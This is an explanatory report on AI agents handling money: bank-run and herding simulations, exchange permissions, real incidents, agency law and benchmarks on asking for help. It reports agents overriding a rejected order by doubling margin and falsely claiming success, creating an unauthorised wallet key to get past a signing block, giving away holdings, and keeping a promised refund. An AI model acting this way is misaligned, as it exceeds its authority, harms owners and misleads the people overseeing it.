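Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI agent in the fund used earlier to illustrate the single cutoff, which has 30 investors who can leave and 20 who can't. One kind learns by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each of these agents keeps a score for staying and a score for leaving. After every round, it moves the score of the action it took one tenth of the way toward the payoff it received.

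These agents did reasonably well when the payoff from staying was predictable. They all left when fund quality (θ) was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above, as would an investor who expected each of the others to be equally likely to stay or leave. They did worse when the researchers made staying a gamble that returned $2 per dollar with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was unchanged, so a risk-neutral investor should have acted the same way.

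In a fund with θ at 0.8, staying is worth $1.60 on average if nobody else leaves, against $1 for leaving. An agent that has learned this gives staying a score of $1.60. A failure pays nothing, so each one cuts the score by a tenth. Five failures in a row bring it to $1.44, $1.30, $1.17, $1.05 and finally 94 cents, at which point leaving looks better. The chance of five straight failures is only about 1 in 3,000, but the agents trained for 500,000 rounds.

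After such a streak, the agent usually leaves, so it seldom sees the good results that would correct its score. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. The agent's departure also forces the fund to sell assets, which lowers the payoff for those who stay and pushes their scores down. The agents kept leaving funds with a θ of up to about 0.85, although above 0.76 staying is better whatever the others do.

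The effect depended on the size of the rare loss. When the researchers let a failed fund pay back 75 cents and reduced the return in good times to keep the average unchanged, the agents switched from leaving to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower. Slower learning delayed the effect but did not prevent it. A trading bot that had learned this way might avoid sound exchanges for years after losing most of a balance in one exchange failure.

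### Thirty copies that disagree

The other kind of agent was a language model, DeepSeek R1, and it handled the gamble well. The researchers read its reasoning to find how many other investors would have to leave before it thought leaving was better. Its figures were almost exactly right. At a θ of 0.60, for example, the copies correctly calculated 20.

The copies made different predictions about how many others would leave. At a θ of 0.55, some stayed because they predicted that everyone would choose the best outcome for the group. Others left because they predicted caution, assumed that the rest were equally likely to stay or leave, or planned for the worst case. All the copies had received identical instructions, with the setting that controls randomness at zero, but tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change their reasoning.

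Giving each copy a private signal, a slightly inaccurate reading of θ, restored agreement. When every copy knows θ exactly, none can tell from it which of several sensible lines of reasoning the others will follow. A copy with a private signal can use it to guess what the others have seen, and so arrive at the single cutoff described earlier. In the version with errors of up to 0.05, all 30 copies reasoned this way. At a θ of 0.55, they all applied the same rule, but 16 left and 14 stayed because their readings differed.

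The agreement may depend on how the researchers described the signals. The instructions gave a formula for each signal and the exact range of its error, as textbooks do for this kind of game, and some copies named the theory in their reasoning. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement if the instructions leave out the structure of the signals, but did not test this. Customers of an exchange learn about its condition from rumours and late payouts, and nobody tells them how large the error in those signals could be.

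In another test, the researchers kept the payoffs the same but removed all mention of funds and money, calling the choices "Action A" and "Action B". Fewer copies then chose the action that corresponded to leaving. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes models more cautious when money is at stake. If so, an owner who describes an account as savings could unintentionally change the agent's exit threshold.

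The model's calm response to the gamble has a drawback for some owners. Its instructions were to maximise its return, and it weighed a small chance of losing everything only by the expected loss. An owner whose whole savings are in the account would want the agent to withdraw at a much lower risk, and may have to say so in the mandate.

### Panic that spreads between banks

Neither of the previous experiments let agents pass on rumours. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Ruaño and Rajan simulated three banks with 50 depositors each, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank. The language model GPT-4.1 mini played each depositor. In each round, the depositor saw the bank's accounts, an estimate of the bank's chance of default, the share of depositors who had just withdrawn and posts by other depositors in its network. It could then write a post. Some depositors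 held deposits at more than one bank.

The simulated Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30 percent of its deposits. The simulated First Republic failed next, after losing 40 percent, while the regional bank lost 6 percent and survived. The real Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic failed in the same order in 2023. But these figures come from a single run, and the researchers scripted part of it, including a steady rise in Silicon Valley Bank's chance of default.

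They also ran 4,900 simulations with different settings. Whether First Republic failed depended heavily on the spillover rate, which measures how strongly bad news about the first bank reaches depositors at the second. First Republic usually survived when the rate was below about 0.10 and usually failed when it was higher. Several channels together did far more harm than any one alone. First Republic failed in 4 of 20 runs with only shared customers, 1 of 20 with only spillover, 13 of 20 with shared customers and a dense network of contacts, and 17 of 20 with all three.

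When the researchers replaced the language model with a simple formula for fear, the tipping point stayed at about the same place. The tipping point therefore seems to come from how the simulation connects the banks, and it isn't evidence of whether AI agents spread panic more readily than people do. The researchers also told the model that rising default risk, worried neighbours and recent withdrawals made a depositor more likely to leave, so it is unsurprising that depositors left for those reasons.

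About 35 percent of insured depositors withdrew, compared with 81 percent of uninsured ones, although in theory a fully insured depositor has no reason to join a run.

### Traders that ignore the crowd

Other experiments suggest that language models follow the crowd too little. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated a laboratory study of 32 financial professionals, replacing them with four language models. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, sees the price and the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Herding means following the earlier trades regardless of the private hint.

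In the basic version, the models followed their hints in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. In a second version, the price responded slowly to trades, so earlier trades contained useful information not yet reflected in the price. The models followed their hints in 97 percent of those decisions, compared with 51 percent for the professionals. The models never herded in either version.

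This apparent discipline was partly a mistake. In one case, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 with a good hint and 30 with a bad one, so it would buy on the first and sell on the second. But it had ignored the earlier trades. With those included, the asset was worth 96 with a good hint and 83 with a bad one, so buying was right in both cases. When the researchers added guidance on how to make the best decision, the models herded 47 percent of the time.

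An agent on an exchange could make the opposite mistake. If large, well-informed customers are leaving and the agent considers only its own successful test withdrawal, it ignores the best evidence available. Hansen and Lee give withdrawals from a truly insolvent bank as an example of justified herding.

The models were also sensitive to the colours of the signals. When green meant good news and red meant bad, they followed their hints in nearly 99 percent of decisions. When the colours were swapped, they did so in only 51 percent, and in a quarter of decisions they traded in the opposite direction, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant. An exchange's status page that shows "withdrawals paused" beside a green light might confuse an agent in the same way. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

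### Why the results disagree

FRAIL's depositors withdrew their money when others did, while Hansen and Lee's traders ignored other traders. Part of the reason is that each withdrawal from FRAIL's bank directly reduced what was left for those who stayed, and the instructions presented withdrawals as a sign of risk. In the trading experiment, by contrast, earlier trades were useful only to a model that worked out what they implied about other traders' hints, and nothing prompted the models to do so.

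Models do follow others when they are shown others' judgments directly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, contrasts the herding experiment with a test called Fin-Bias, in which models copied analysts' ratings that the researchers had given them. An agent may therefore overlook a slow drain from an exchange's wallets but react strongly to a post that says "everyone is withdrawing".

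Timing explains much of the difference between FRAIL and the fund experiment. In the fund experiment, each copy of DeepSeek R1 made one decision and the experiment ended, so if a third of them left, the result was a partial withdrawal. In FRAIL, if a third of depositors leave in one round, the rest read about it in the next. The same mild disagreement could therefore look harmless in the fund experiment and destroy the bank in FRAIL. The fund also could not run out of money, because 20 of its 50 investors never left.

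The choice of model may also matter. The fund experiment used only a DeepSeek model, and a newer DeepSeek model was the one whose bank always survived in FRAIL. Anand and colleagues might have seen far more withdrawals with a GPT model.

Experiments on price bubbles show a similar split. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models mostly traded near an asset's true value, whereas human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The task gave the models the expected dividends and the interest rate, so they could calculate that value. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concluded that it is hard to know whether a market of such agents will produce a bubble. In another simulation covered by the survey, with up to 1,000 agents, optimistic beliefs spread until a bubble formed.

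Language models seem fairly dependable when the answer follows from figures they have, but they become hard to predict when it depends on what other agents will do. When an exchange is late with payouts, its customers don't have the figures, and the right decision also depends on what other customers do.

### A late delivery and a letter to the FBI

A single agent can misread a delay on its own. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine to manage over many months, with a fee of $2 a day. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived before it had, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. The model also misremembered the rules, thinking the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the simulation would end only if it could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

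The model decided to close the business, but the simulation had no option for this. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee, as its rules specified. The model took the charges for theft and wrote to the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. In another run, the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had taken its money without sending the goods, and made increasingly wild threats of legal action.

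Both models interpreted an ordinary delay as failure or fraud, and then took later events as confirmation. An agent that had decided its exchange was insolvent could likewise take a routine maintenance notice as confirmation. An owner would not have predicted this from the averages, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money over all its runs than the human who tried the same task.

Newer models have managed the business far more steadily. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year in a later version of the test. It had different faults, such as promising a customer a refund and then deciding to keep the money. Good results in a long simulation are some evidence that a model will keep acting sensibly when a payment is late, but they don't show that it can tell a late payment from a default.

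### The missing experiment

None of these experiments requires an agent to estimate the probability of default from evidence like a vague notice and a payout that is six hours late, which is the hardest part of the opening example. FRAIL gives depositors the bank's true accounts, Ruaño and Rajan give them a probability of default, and Anand and colleagues give investors either the fund's quality or a reading with a known error. In all three studies, agents can only stay or leave completely. They can't make a test withdrawal, withdraw part of the money or ask an owner.

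Newer work does not appear to have filled the gap. The November 2026 survey of AI trading agents found that no study had tested which kind of herding prevails in live markets or recorded coordination there between different firms' agents.

Researchers could build the missing experiment from real cases. They could give an agent the notices, wallet balances, prices and customer complaints about a platform in the order they appeared, with names and dates changed, and stop when the agent has to decide what to do. Two possible cases are Uphold's delays in November 2026 and AscendEX's unpaid withdrawals in June, provided the model's training data ended before both. The agent could wait, make a test withdrawal, withdraw some or all of the money, or write to the owner, who would answer after five hours.

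Scoring would have to count both needless withdrawals, which cost $200 each on the earlier figures, and missed failures, which cost $30,000 each. At those costs, an agent that withdrew after every late payout would score well even if it couldn't tell a failing platform from a healthy one, so the test would also need positions that are expensive to close. It would also need many more false alarms than failures, in roughly the proportion found on real platforms, which nobody has yet measured.

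## What agents with real money may do, and what they have done

The simulated depositors could always ask for their money, but exchanges don't let most of the AI agents that trade for real owners withdraw funds.

### Who may trade and who may withdraw

Binance opened Agent OS, its service for outside AI agents, in August 2026. An owner connects an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude Code to a separate sub-account and, according to Binance's documentation, has to move money into it by hand. The agent can trade coins, margin positions and futures, and move money between wallets inside the sub-account. It cannot pull more from the main account, and no setting allows it to send funds to an outside address.

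24matins' *Binance ouvre le trading aux IA avec des garde-fous très limités* (2026) reports that Binance does not separately cap how much an agent can trade or lose, so the effective limit is the money in the sub-account. The owner can approve every order or let the agent act alone. Binance's setup guide describes only the first option, where the agent repeats the details of each order, cancellation or transfer and waits for the owner's approval. Binance also sells its own agent, AI Pro, which trades through a key that cannot withdraw or transfer money.

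Coinbase lets agents trade crypto, American stocks and futures, but its agent tools cannot withdraw crypto or cash, except to pay approved data suppliers up to 5 USDC at a time. The owner can set a maximum for each order and for any 24-hour period, but neither limit applies by default. Coinbase enforces these limits on its own servers, so the agent cannot change them, whatever its instructions.

Agents with the same permissions can behave differently. In Coinbase's tests, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation before placing an order, while ChatGPT placed it immediately. Weaker models sometimes traded against the wrong currency, such as dollars instead of USDC, a mistake that could have been expensive on the weekend when USDC fell to 87 cents.

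Kraken, another American exchange, does let an agent using its software start a withdrawal if the owner has turned on a service called "funding", which is off by default. The software sends the owner a request to approve each withdrawal through the AI app. Some apps can't display that request. Unless such an app has its own approval prompt, the withdrawal goes ahead once the model marks the call as acknowledged. An owner can also switch the approvals off. It is fairly hard to enable withdrawals by accident, because Kraken's ordinary browser sign-in creates a key that has no withdrawal rights and expires within 90 days, according to its installation guide.

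The exchange Bybit follows the stricter pattern, having announced sub-accounts for agents in which withdrawals are disabled and the owner caps holdings and borrowing. Wallets outside exchanges vary more. Circle, the issuer of USDC, lets the owner of an agent's wallet set transfer limits and lists of permitted destinations, and confirms each change with an emailed code. On the TON blockchain, an agent with an active key controls its wallet's entire balance, so TON advises owners to put in only what they can risk.

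| Product | Can the agent send money out? | Limits the owner can set |
|---|---|---|
| Binance Agent OS | No | The amount in the sub-account; approval of each order |
| Coinbase for Agents | No, apart from small payments for data | Dollars per order and per 24 hours |
| Bybit AI Sub-Account | No | Holdings and borrowing |
| Kraken's agent software | Yes, if the owner turns it on | Key permissions; approval of each withdrawal |
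| Circle agent wallet | Yes | Transfer limits; permitted destinations |
| TON agentic wallet | Yes, the whole balance | The amount in the wallet |

### An agent that cannot leave

An agent that can't withdraw is much harder to rob. A forged message with a "recovery" address may fool the agent, but it can't send the coins there. On the night of the late payout, though, the same restriction stops the agent from moving its owner's money off the exchange.

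The sub-account makes this worse because it can limit the agent to the money that is not worth moving. In the opening example, the owner might have put only the $10,000 for margin trading into the sub-account and left the other $40,000 in the main account. The agent could watch the $40,000 if the owner had granted a read-only view, but could not move it. At an estimated risk of 3 percent, the earlier arithmetic showed that it was worth moving the $40,000 but not the $10,000.

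The agent can still make the owner's exit quicker. Between two and seven in the morning, it could cancel open orders and exchange a coin that the platform has stopped paying out for one that can still be withdrawn, as Mt. Gox customers did with their dollars. It could also close the borrowed position if the estimated risk rose far enough. The owner would then wake to a message and a balance ready to withdraw. This would have worked at FTX but not at AscendEX, where payouts had already stopped.

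Even these steps depend on the settings. If the owner has to approve every order, the agent can't cancel one until seven o'clock. On Coinbase, spending limits never stop an agent from canceling an order or closing a position, so an agent with a $1,000 daily limit could still close a $30,000 futures trade. But selling coins the owner holds outright may count as a new order. If it does, swapping $40,000 of them at $1,000 a day would take 40 days.

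Owners can act faster by using Binance's emergency stop, which disconnects every agent and closes all the sub-account's positions and orders in one step. The money stays on Binance until the owner moves it.

Letting an agent withdraw money is worthwhile only if it prevents more losses than it causes. Suppose a small exchange has a 5 percent chance each year of a failure that costs customers 60 percent of their money, and that in one such failure out of five, the agent could withdraw everything in time but the owner, asleep or travelling, could not. Permission to withdraw would then save the owner an average of 5% × 60% × 20%, or 0.6 percent of the balance a year, which is $300 on $50,000. But the same permission could allow a thief or an agent's mistake to empty the account. If the yearly chance of that is above 0.6 percent, or about 1 in 170, the owner is better off not giving the agent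 permission. At a large exchange with a 0.5 percent yearly chance of failure, the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 1,700.

Nobody has good figures for how often agents lose a whole balance, so nobody can say which side of that line a typical owner is on. The ban on withdrawals is probably right for a large exchange. The case for it is much less clear for a small one, where keeping less money may be the better answer.

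A list of permitted destinations can restrict an agent to sending money only to its owner's own wallet. A thief who takes control of the agent then gains little by making it withdraw, and a confused agent can at worst pay some fees and interrupt the trading. Circle offers this kind of control for its wallets. An exchange that offered it to agents would remove most of the conflict between protecting the money from theft and letting the agent withdraw it.

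### When the exchange cuts off the agent

An exchange can also revoke an agent's access during an incident. Trading software usually connects to an exchange through an API key, a code that lets a program use the account. SignalPlus, which makes options-trading software, held such keys for its customers. Early on 4 November 2026, it found that an attacker had got into an engineer's computer through a fake Teams meeting invitation, according to the Taiwanese report 品傳媒's *SignalPlus遭駭損失不到8.2萬美元 幣安、Deribit全面撤銷其API金鑰* (2026).

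The next day Binance and the derivatives exchange Deribit removed every key linked to SignalPlus (Lyon, *Binance drops SignalPlus API keys after potential hack*, 2026). Customers lost their automated trading links to both exchanges. SignalPlus estimated the losses at less than $82,000 and promised to repay affected users in full (EconoTimes, *Binance and Deribit Revoke SignalPlus API Keys After Security Concern*, 2026).

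The exchanges had good reason to act quickly. Denying a key permission to withdraw reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it. As 品傳媒 notes, a thief with a leaked key can still place trades. For example, the thief could make the victim's account buy an obscure coin at a hugely inflated price from an account the thief controls.

But Binance was still restoring withdrawals after its own theft, and an agent connected through SignalPlus could no longer cancel an order there, close a position or read the balance. Binance told users to check their positions and open orders themselves, and to wait for the all-clear from SignalPlus before reconnecting any keys. The agent could only write to its owner, and it could not have told the owner what the account contained.

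An agent might also mistake the loss of access for a sign that the exchange is failing. It can partly check this by requesting market prices, which exchanges let anyone read without a key. If prices still load and only the account requests fail, a cancelled key is the more likely cause. The owner can find out for certain by logging in.

Kraken offers a "dead man's switch" for lost connections, which cancels all open orders if the owner's program stops sending regular signals. It does not close positions, so one opened with borrowed money would stay open with nobody watching it.

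### Mistakes with real money

In February 2026, someone on social media asked a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde for a small donation, and the bot sent its entire holding of a memecoin, a token whose value rests on a joke or a trend. The bot's creator, Nik Pash, worked at OpenAI. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-written entry in that organisation's incident monitor, values the tokens at $441,000. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) gives $250,000 for what appears to be the same event.

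It isn't clear which figure is more accurate. A memecoin's price can halve within hours, so the two figures may be based on prices for the same tokens at different times. Both may also overstate the loss, because the bot probably could not have sold so large a holding at the quoted price.

Lobstar Wilde could make this mistake because it could send tokens to anyone, which an agent on Binance or Coinbase could not have done. Finder holds users responsible for such losses, and both exchanges state in their terms for agents that the user alone must supervise the agent.

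Two smaller cases are more relevant to a platform in trouble, because in both the agent found a way around something that blocked it. Both come from Cobo, which sells crypto custody and wallet controls and so gains if readers conclude that agents need such controls.

In the first, a user told an agent on 26 March 2026 to bet on bitcoin with ten times leverage on Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, and to put up 0.1 SOL (Solana's coin) as margin. Drift rejected the order because the margin was worth $8.32 and it required $8.52. A margin of 0.103 SOL would have been enough, but the agent doubled it to 0.2 SOL without asking and reported that the transaction had succeeded. The user noticed seven minutes later that the wallet was 0.1 SOL short. Cobo's *Silent Override* (2026) adds that the agent admitted what it had done only when the user questioned it.

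In the second, which Cobo's staff came across while testing wallets for agents, a user asked for $2 worth of tokens on the betting site Polymarket. The purchase needed a digital signature, and the agent wrongly concluded that the user's wallet could not provide one. It created a new private key, moved the $2 to a new address and bought the tokens from there. The user did not control that address, and its key existed only in the agent's temporary memory. If the session had ended, the tokens would have been lost for good, according to Cobo's *The $2 Lost in "Shadow Custody"* (2026).

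Cobo blames training that rewards models for completing tasks. That may be right, but two anecdotes can't establish it or show how common such behaviour is, and Cobo does not name the models. Cobo's more practical claim is that a limit written into an agent's instructions is weaker than one enforced by separate software. Coinbase already enforces its limits through separate software.

A suspended payout is the kind of obstacle that stopped these agents. Suppose the owner has told an agent with withdrawal rights to send $40,000 to a bank account, but the exchange has paused bank payments. The agent could instead buy bitcoin and send it to a wallet it creates. But if it keeps the wallet's key only in temporary memory, it may lose all the money after getting it off the exchange.

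The false report of success would do more harm in a crisis than on an ordinary day. An exchange short of money may accept a withdrawal request and leave it in a queue. If the agent tells its owner that the withdrawal has succeeded, the owner will see no need to act. Kraken's approval step has a related weakness. If an app doesn't show the owner the withdrawal request, an agent that tries to get around obstacles could mark the request as acknowledged itself.

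### What trading contests measure

The best-known public tests of agents with real money are trading contests. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 started in October 2025, six language models each traded $10,000 on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Two had made a profit when the first season ended in November.

A contest of this kind ranks agents by profit over a few weeks. This is a noisy measure even of trading skill, since a single trade made with borrowed money can decide the ranking. The ranking doesn't measure how well an agent judges an exchange, because the organisers choose one exchange for all the agents and none can move its money elsewhere. If the exchange failed, all the agents would lose together and the ranking would stay the same. At the historical closure rate of about 0.2 percent a week, an exchange also has less than a 1 percent chance of closing during a three-week contest.

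Ranking by profit can even reward the wrong choice. In a contest on FTX that ended on 1 November 2022, an agent that had distrusted the exchange and withdrawn in September would have finished behind every trader with a profit. FTX filed for bankruptcy ten days later, and that agent would have been the only one that still had its money. To measure this judgement, a contest would have to let agents choose between several exchanges and count their money only after it had reached an outside account.

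There is also little evidence yet from ordinary customers' agents. The American broker Robinhood let agents trade stocks and then options, but The Information wrote that it was probably too soon for the firms involved to judge how well the agents were trading.

### No known case of an agent at a failing exchange

There appears to be no published account of a deployed agent deciding what to do while its owner's exchange was freezing or failing. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because Agent OS had been open for two months when thieves robbed Binance, so some agents were very probably connected when withdrawals stopped. The closest case is the AscendEX customer whose software connection began to fail, but the customer did not describe any decision by an agent.

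Figures from the exchanges don't show how agents responded. IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) reports the net outflow from Binance after the theft, but this is a total for all customers. Agents connected through Agent OS could not have withdrawn any of it themselves, though some may have advised their owners to withdraw.

Incident collections have a different gap, because they leave out most good decisions by agents. The OECD's monitor lists Lobstar Wilde as an incident because the bot lost money. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* lists the launch of Agent OS only as a hazard, since nobody had reported any harm. An agent that woke its owner in time, or correctly ignored a late payout, would cause no harm and so would not appear as an incident.

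A useful record of one episode would need to contain:

- the notices, prices, balances and complaints that the agent had seen, with the times;
- its estimate of the chance of failure, written down before anyone knew the outcome;
- its permissions at that moment, including any limits on orders;
- every action it tried, with the exchange's response, and whether any money arrived;
- its messages to the owner and how long the owner took to answer;
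- what customers eventually got back.

No single company has all of this. Binance can see an agent's orders, but the reasoning takes place on the owner's computer or in the AI app, as Binance executive Jeff Li told 24matins. *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs* (Chepkova, 2026) describes the same division. The exchange therefore couldn't tell whether an agent sold over concerns about insolvency or because the price was falling. The owner, or the company that runs the AI app, would have to supply the reasons.

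The records would also have to cover the many late payouts at platforms that did not fail. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers could start with those, since delays like the ones at Uphold are far more common than failures. Within a few months, it might learn how often its agents raise false alarms. To learn whether they would recognise an exchange about to fail as FTX did, it would need records from exchanges that later failed, and a single company might wait years to collect more than a handful.

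## When the agent should act and when it should ask

An owner who lets an agent withdraw money has to decide how freely it may do so when nobody is awake to approve it. People have faced the same problem with human agents for centuries. Lawyers call the person who instructs an agent the principal, which here is the owner.

### Rules for human agents

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), whose rules American courts often follow, a human agent must stay within the authority the principal has given and obey lawful instructions. That authority covers whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants at the time, judging by what the principal has said and done. It includes implied authority, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes as authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Someone hired to trade bitcoin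 could probably cancel an order at an absurd price, but could hardly claim implied authority to empty the account.

Authority can also lapse without anyone revoking it. Under the Restatement, it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose an owner has told an assistant to pay $2,000 into an exchange every Friday. If the exchange stops paying out customers' money, the assistant should hold back the next payment, even though the owner hasn't cancelled the instruction.

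A human agent must also keep the principal informed. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the Restatement's duty to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's duties. The paper adds that an agent must sometimes ask what an unclear instruction means. An assistant who noticed the late payout and told nobody would probably have breached the duty to inform, even if leaving the money there was reasonable.

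### Emergencies

Some American states let an agent disobey an instruction in an emergency. The California Civil Code's *Power to disobey instructions*, enacted in 1872, allows this when disobeying is "clearly for the interest" of the principal and there is no time to communicate with the principal. Montana's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) is almost identical.

A Lumen Learning textbook gives a similar rule for acts that would normally need specific permission. If the agent cannot practicably reach the principal, it may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. The textbook's example comes from the Second World War, when an American company sold champagne with a red stripe that infringed a French producer's trademark. The producer's American importer had no express authority to sue and could not contact the producer in occupied France. The court let the importer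 sue to protect the producer's property.

English law has a narrower doctrine called agency of necessity. It grew out of shipping, where a captain far from home might have to sell cargo or pledge the ship to finish the voyage. An Australian textbook from Thomson Reuters lists four conditions: the agent holds someone else's property, there is a commercial need to act, contacting the owner is impossible or extraordinarily difficult, and the agent acts in good faith. Vollans's *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* notes that "this strange notion" was one judge's description of the doctrine.

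Two English cases from the 1920s show how strictly judges applied these conditions. In one, a railway company sold a load of tomatoes that were going bad during a strike, and lost because it could have contacted the owner first. In the other, *Prager v Blatspiel*, London fur dealers sold skins belonging to a customer in Romania whom they could not reach during the First World War. They lost because furs keep in cold storage, so there was no need to sell, and because the judge did not believe they had acted in good faith.

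Moving coins to the owner's own wallet is more like storing the furs than selling them, so it would be easier to defend than a sale at a bad price. But an owner asleep beside a telephone is not extraordinarily difficult to contact, so an agent that had not tried to wake the owner would probably fail the English test. The Californian rule is looser, though a court might doubt that withdrawing the coins was "clearly" in the owner's interest when the exchange had a 90 percent chance of surviving. An owner who wants the agent to act at night should therefore authorise it in advance.

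### Who pays when software gets it wrong

None of these rules applies directly to an AI agent. A comment in the Restatement says that, at least for now, computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) likewise argues that agency law can guide the design of such software only by analogy. A human agent who exceeds their authority becomes liable for what they did, but a program has no money to pay damages.

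The loss therefore falls on a person or a company. Desai and Riedl describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed. The same argument would probably fail for an owner who told an exchange that the agent, not the owner, had ordered a withdrawal. A person who acts through a human agent is bound if their own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls this ostensible authority. An owner who gives an agent a key with withdrawal rights has given the exchange good reason to believe that the agent is authorized to withdraw funds.

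The owner might instead sue the company that supplied the agent. In *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto*, Klungness and Rosenthal, lawyers at the firm Fenwick, warn such companies about claims for negligence or a faulty product and advise them to limit their liability in their terms of service. Owners who accepted those terms may recover little.

Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two other companies have proposed a kind of insurance, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* Under their Agentic Risk Standard, a supplier would post collateral before its agent touched a customer's money, and an underwriter could promise to repay losses in return for a premium. This would suit a clear mistake, such as a bet the owner never authorised. It is harder to apply when an agent leaves money on an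 exchange with a 0.3 percent risk of failure and the exchange then fails. The agent's decision may have been sound, so the policy would have to define an error without relying on the outcome.

### What regulators have said

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, lists risks of AI agents in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025). One is that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". Ruppert, a FINRA executive, repeats the list in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* and notes that his observations create no new rules. Existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. The law firm Debevoise, in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), highlights the advice on monitoring generative AI, which includes logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used and having people check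 the results. Such logs would also help settle later disputes about what an agent had authority to do.

FINRA went further in its next report, published on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists FINRA's suggested safeguards, which include making clear who can shut agents down and giving agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. An agent without that access could only warn that a platform seemed to be in distress.

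FINRA wrote this advice for brokerage firms, so it doesn't bind an individual whose own agent trades on a crypto exchange. The Federal Trade Commission has a wider reach, and Klungness and Rosenthal report that it has repeatedly warned that the usual rules against misleading consumers also apply to services that use AI. These measures would mostly stop agents from doing too much, so an agent could follow all of them and still fail to act while its owner's exchange collapsed.

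### What waiting costs

Suppose that the exchange has a 10 percent chance of failing and that a failure would cost the owner 60 percent of $50,000, or $30,000. If the exchange is failing, it may stop withdrawals at any moment, at a rate h of 5 percent an hour. The average cost of waiting t hours before withdrawing is

p × L × balance × (1 − e^(−ht)).

The last factor is the chance that a failing exchange closes withdrawals before the wait ends. Over eight hours that chance is about 33%, so waiting has an expected cost of 10% × $30,000 × 33%, or about $990. The expected cost is about $37 for a fifteen-minute wait and about $660 for the five hours until the owner wakes.

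The 10 percent is close to the 12 percent reached earlier for an exchange with both a margin suspension and late payouts. Both figures rest on assumptions, as does the 5 percent an hour. At FTX, withdrawals stayed open for six days after the leak, which would fit a rate of about 0.7 percent an hour. At that rate, waiting eight hours would cost only about $160. But withdrawals stayed open for less than two days after the head of Binance announced that he would sell FTX's token, so the rate had at least tripled. An agent should expect the rate to rise when news spreads, and should wait less time when it does.

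Asking can be worth this cost only if the answer might change the decision. Leaving a sound exchange costs the owner $200 in fees. If the owner could always tell whether an alarm was false, asking at a 10 percent risk would save that $200 nine times out of ten, or $180 on average. The cost of waiting would use up this saving in about 75 minutes, or about 37 minutes if the owner could recognise only half of the false alarms.

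Asking first is better when the agent would have to sell at a poor price, making the cost of leaving $2,500. Asking the all-knowing owner then costs about $1,160 on average, even if the reply takes eight hours, compared with $2,500 for leaving at once and $3,000 for staying. No real owner knows that much about an exchange, but the owner may know that a sale would trigger a tax bill or that the money is needed for rent next week, which an agent can rarely find out by itself. The agent should therefore usually act first and report afterwards when leaving is cheap, but ask first when it is expensive.

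### Do models know when to ask?

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. The model could recover a fact only by asking a simulated human a relevant question. Four leading models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the facts, but 5 to 39 percent when they had to ask.

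Claude Opus 4.6 did best and asked about 61 percent of the missing facts, though almost half of its questions were irrelevant. GPT-5.3-Codex did worst and asked about 14 percent. Models that did not ask usually guessed confidently instead.

These scores overstate the problem for a decision that depends on one missing fact, because the average task had 3.8 gaps and a model had to close all of them. A model with a 61 percent chance of finding each gap would find them all in about 15 percent of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once about 39 percent of the time, which is Claude's score.

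The same model found only 11 percent of the gaps when it could read the task but not explore the database. An agent may likewise need to investigate before it knows what to ask. For example, "A payout is late, what should I do?" is a poor question if a two-minute check would show that coin withdrawals still work.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should. It uses 263 tasks, each in two versions. The agent should act in one version, but in the other a single change, such as conflicting records or a failed tool, means that it should refuse or ask. An agent gets a pair right only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets none right, and one that chooses at random gets at most a quarter. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of pairs right, and 13 models got less than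 half.

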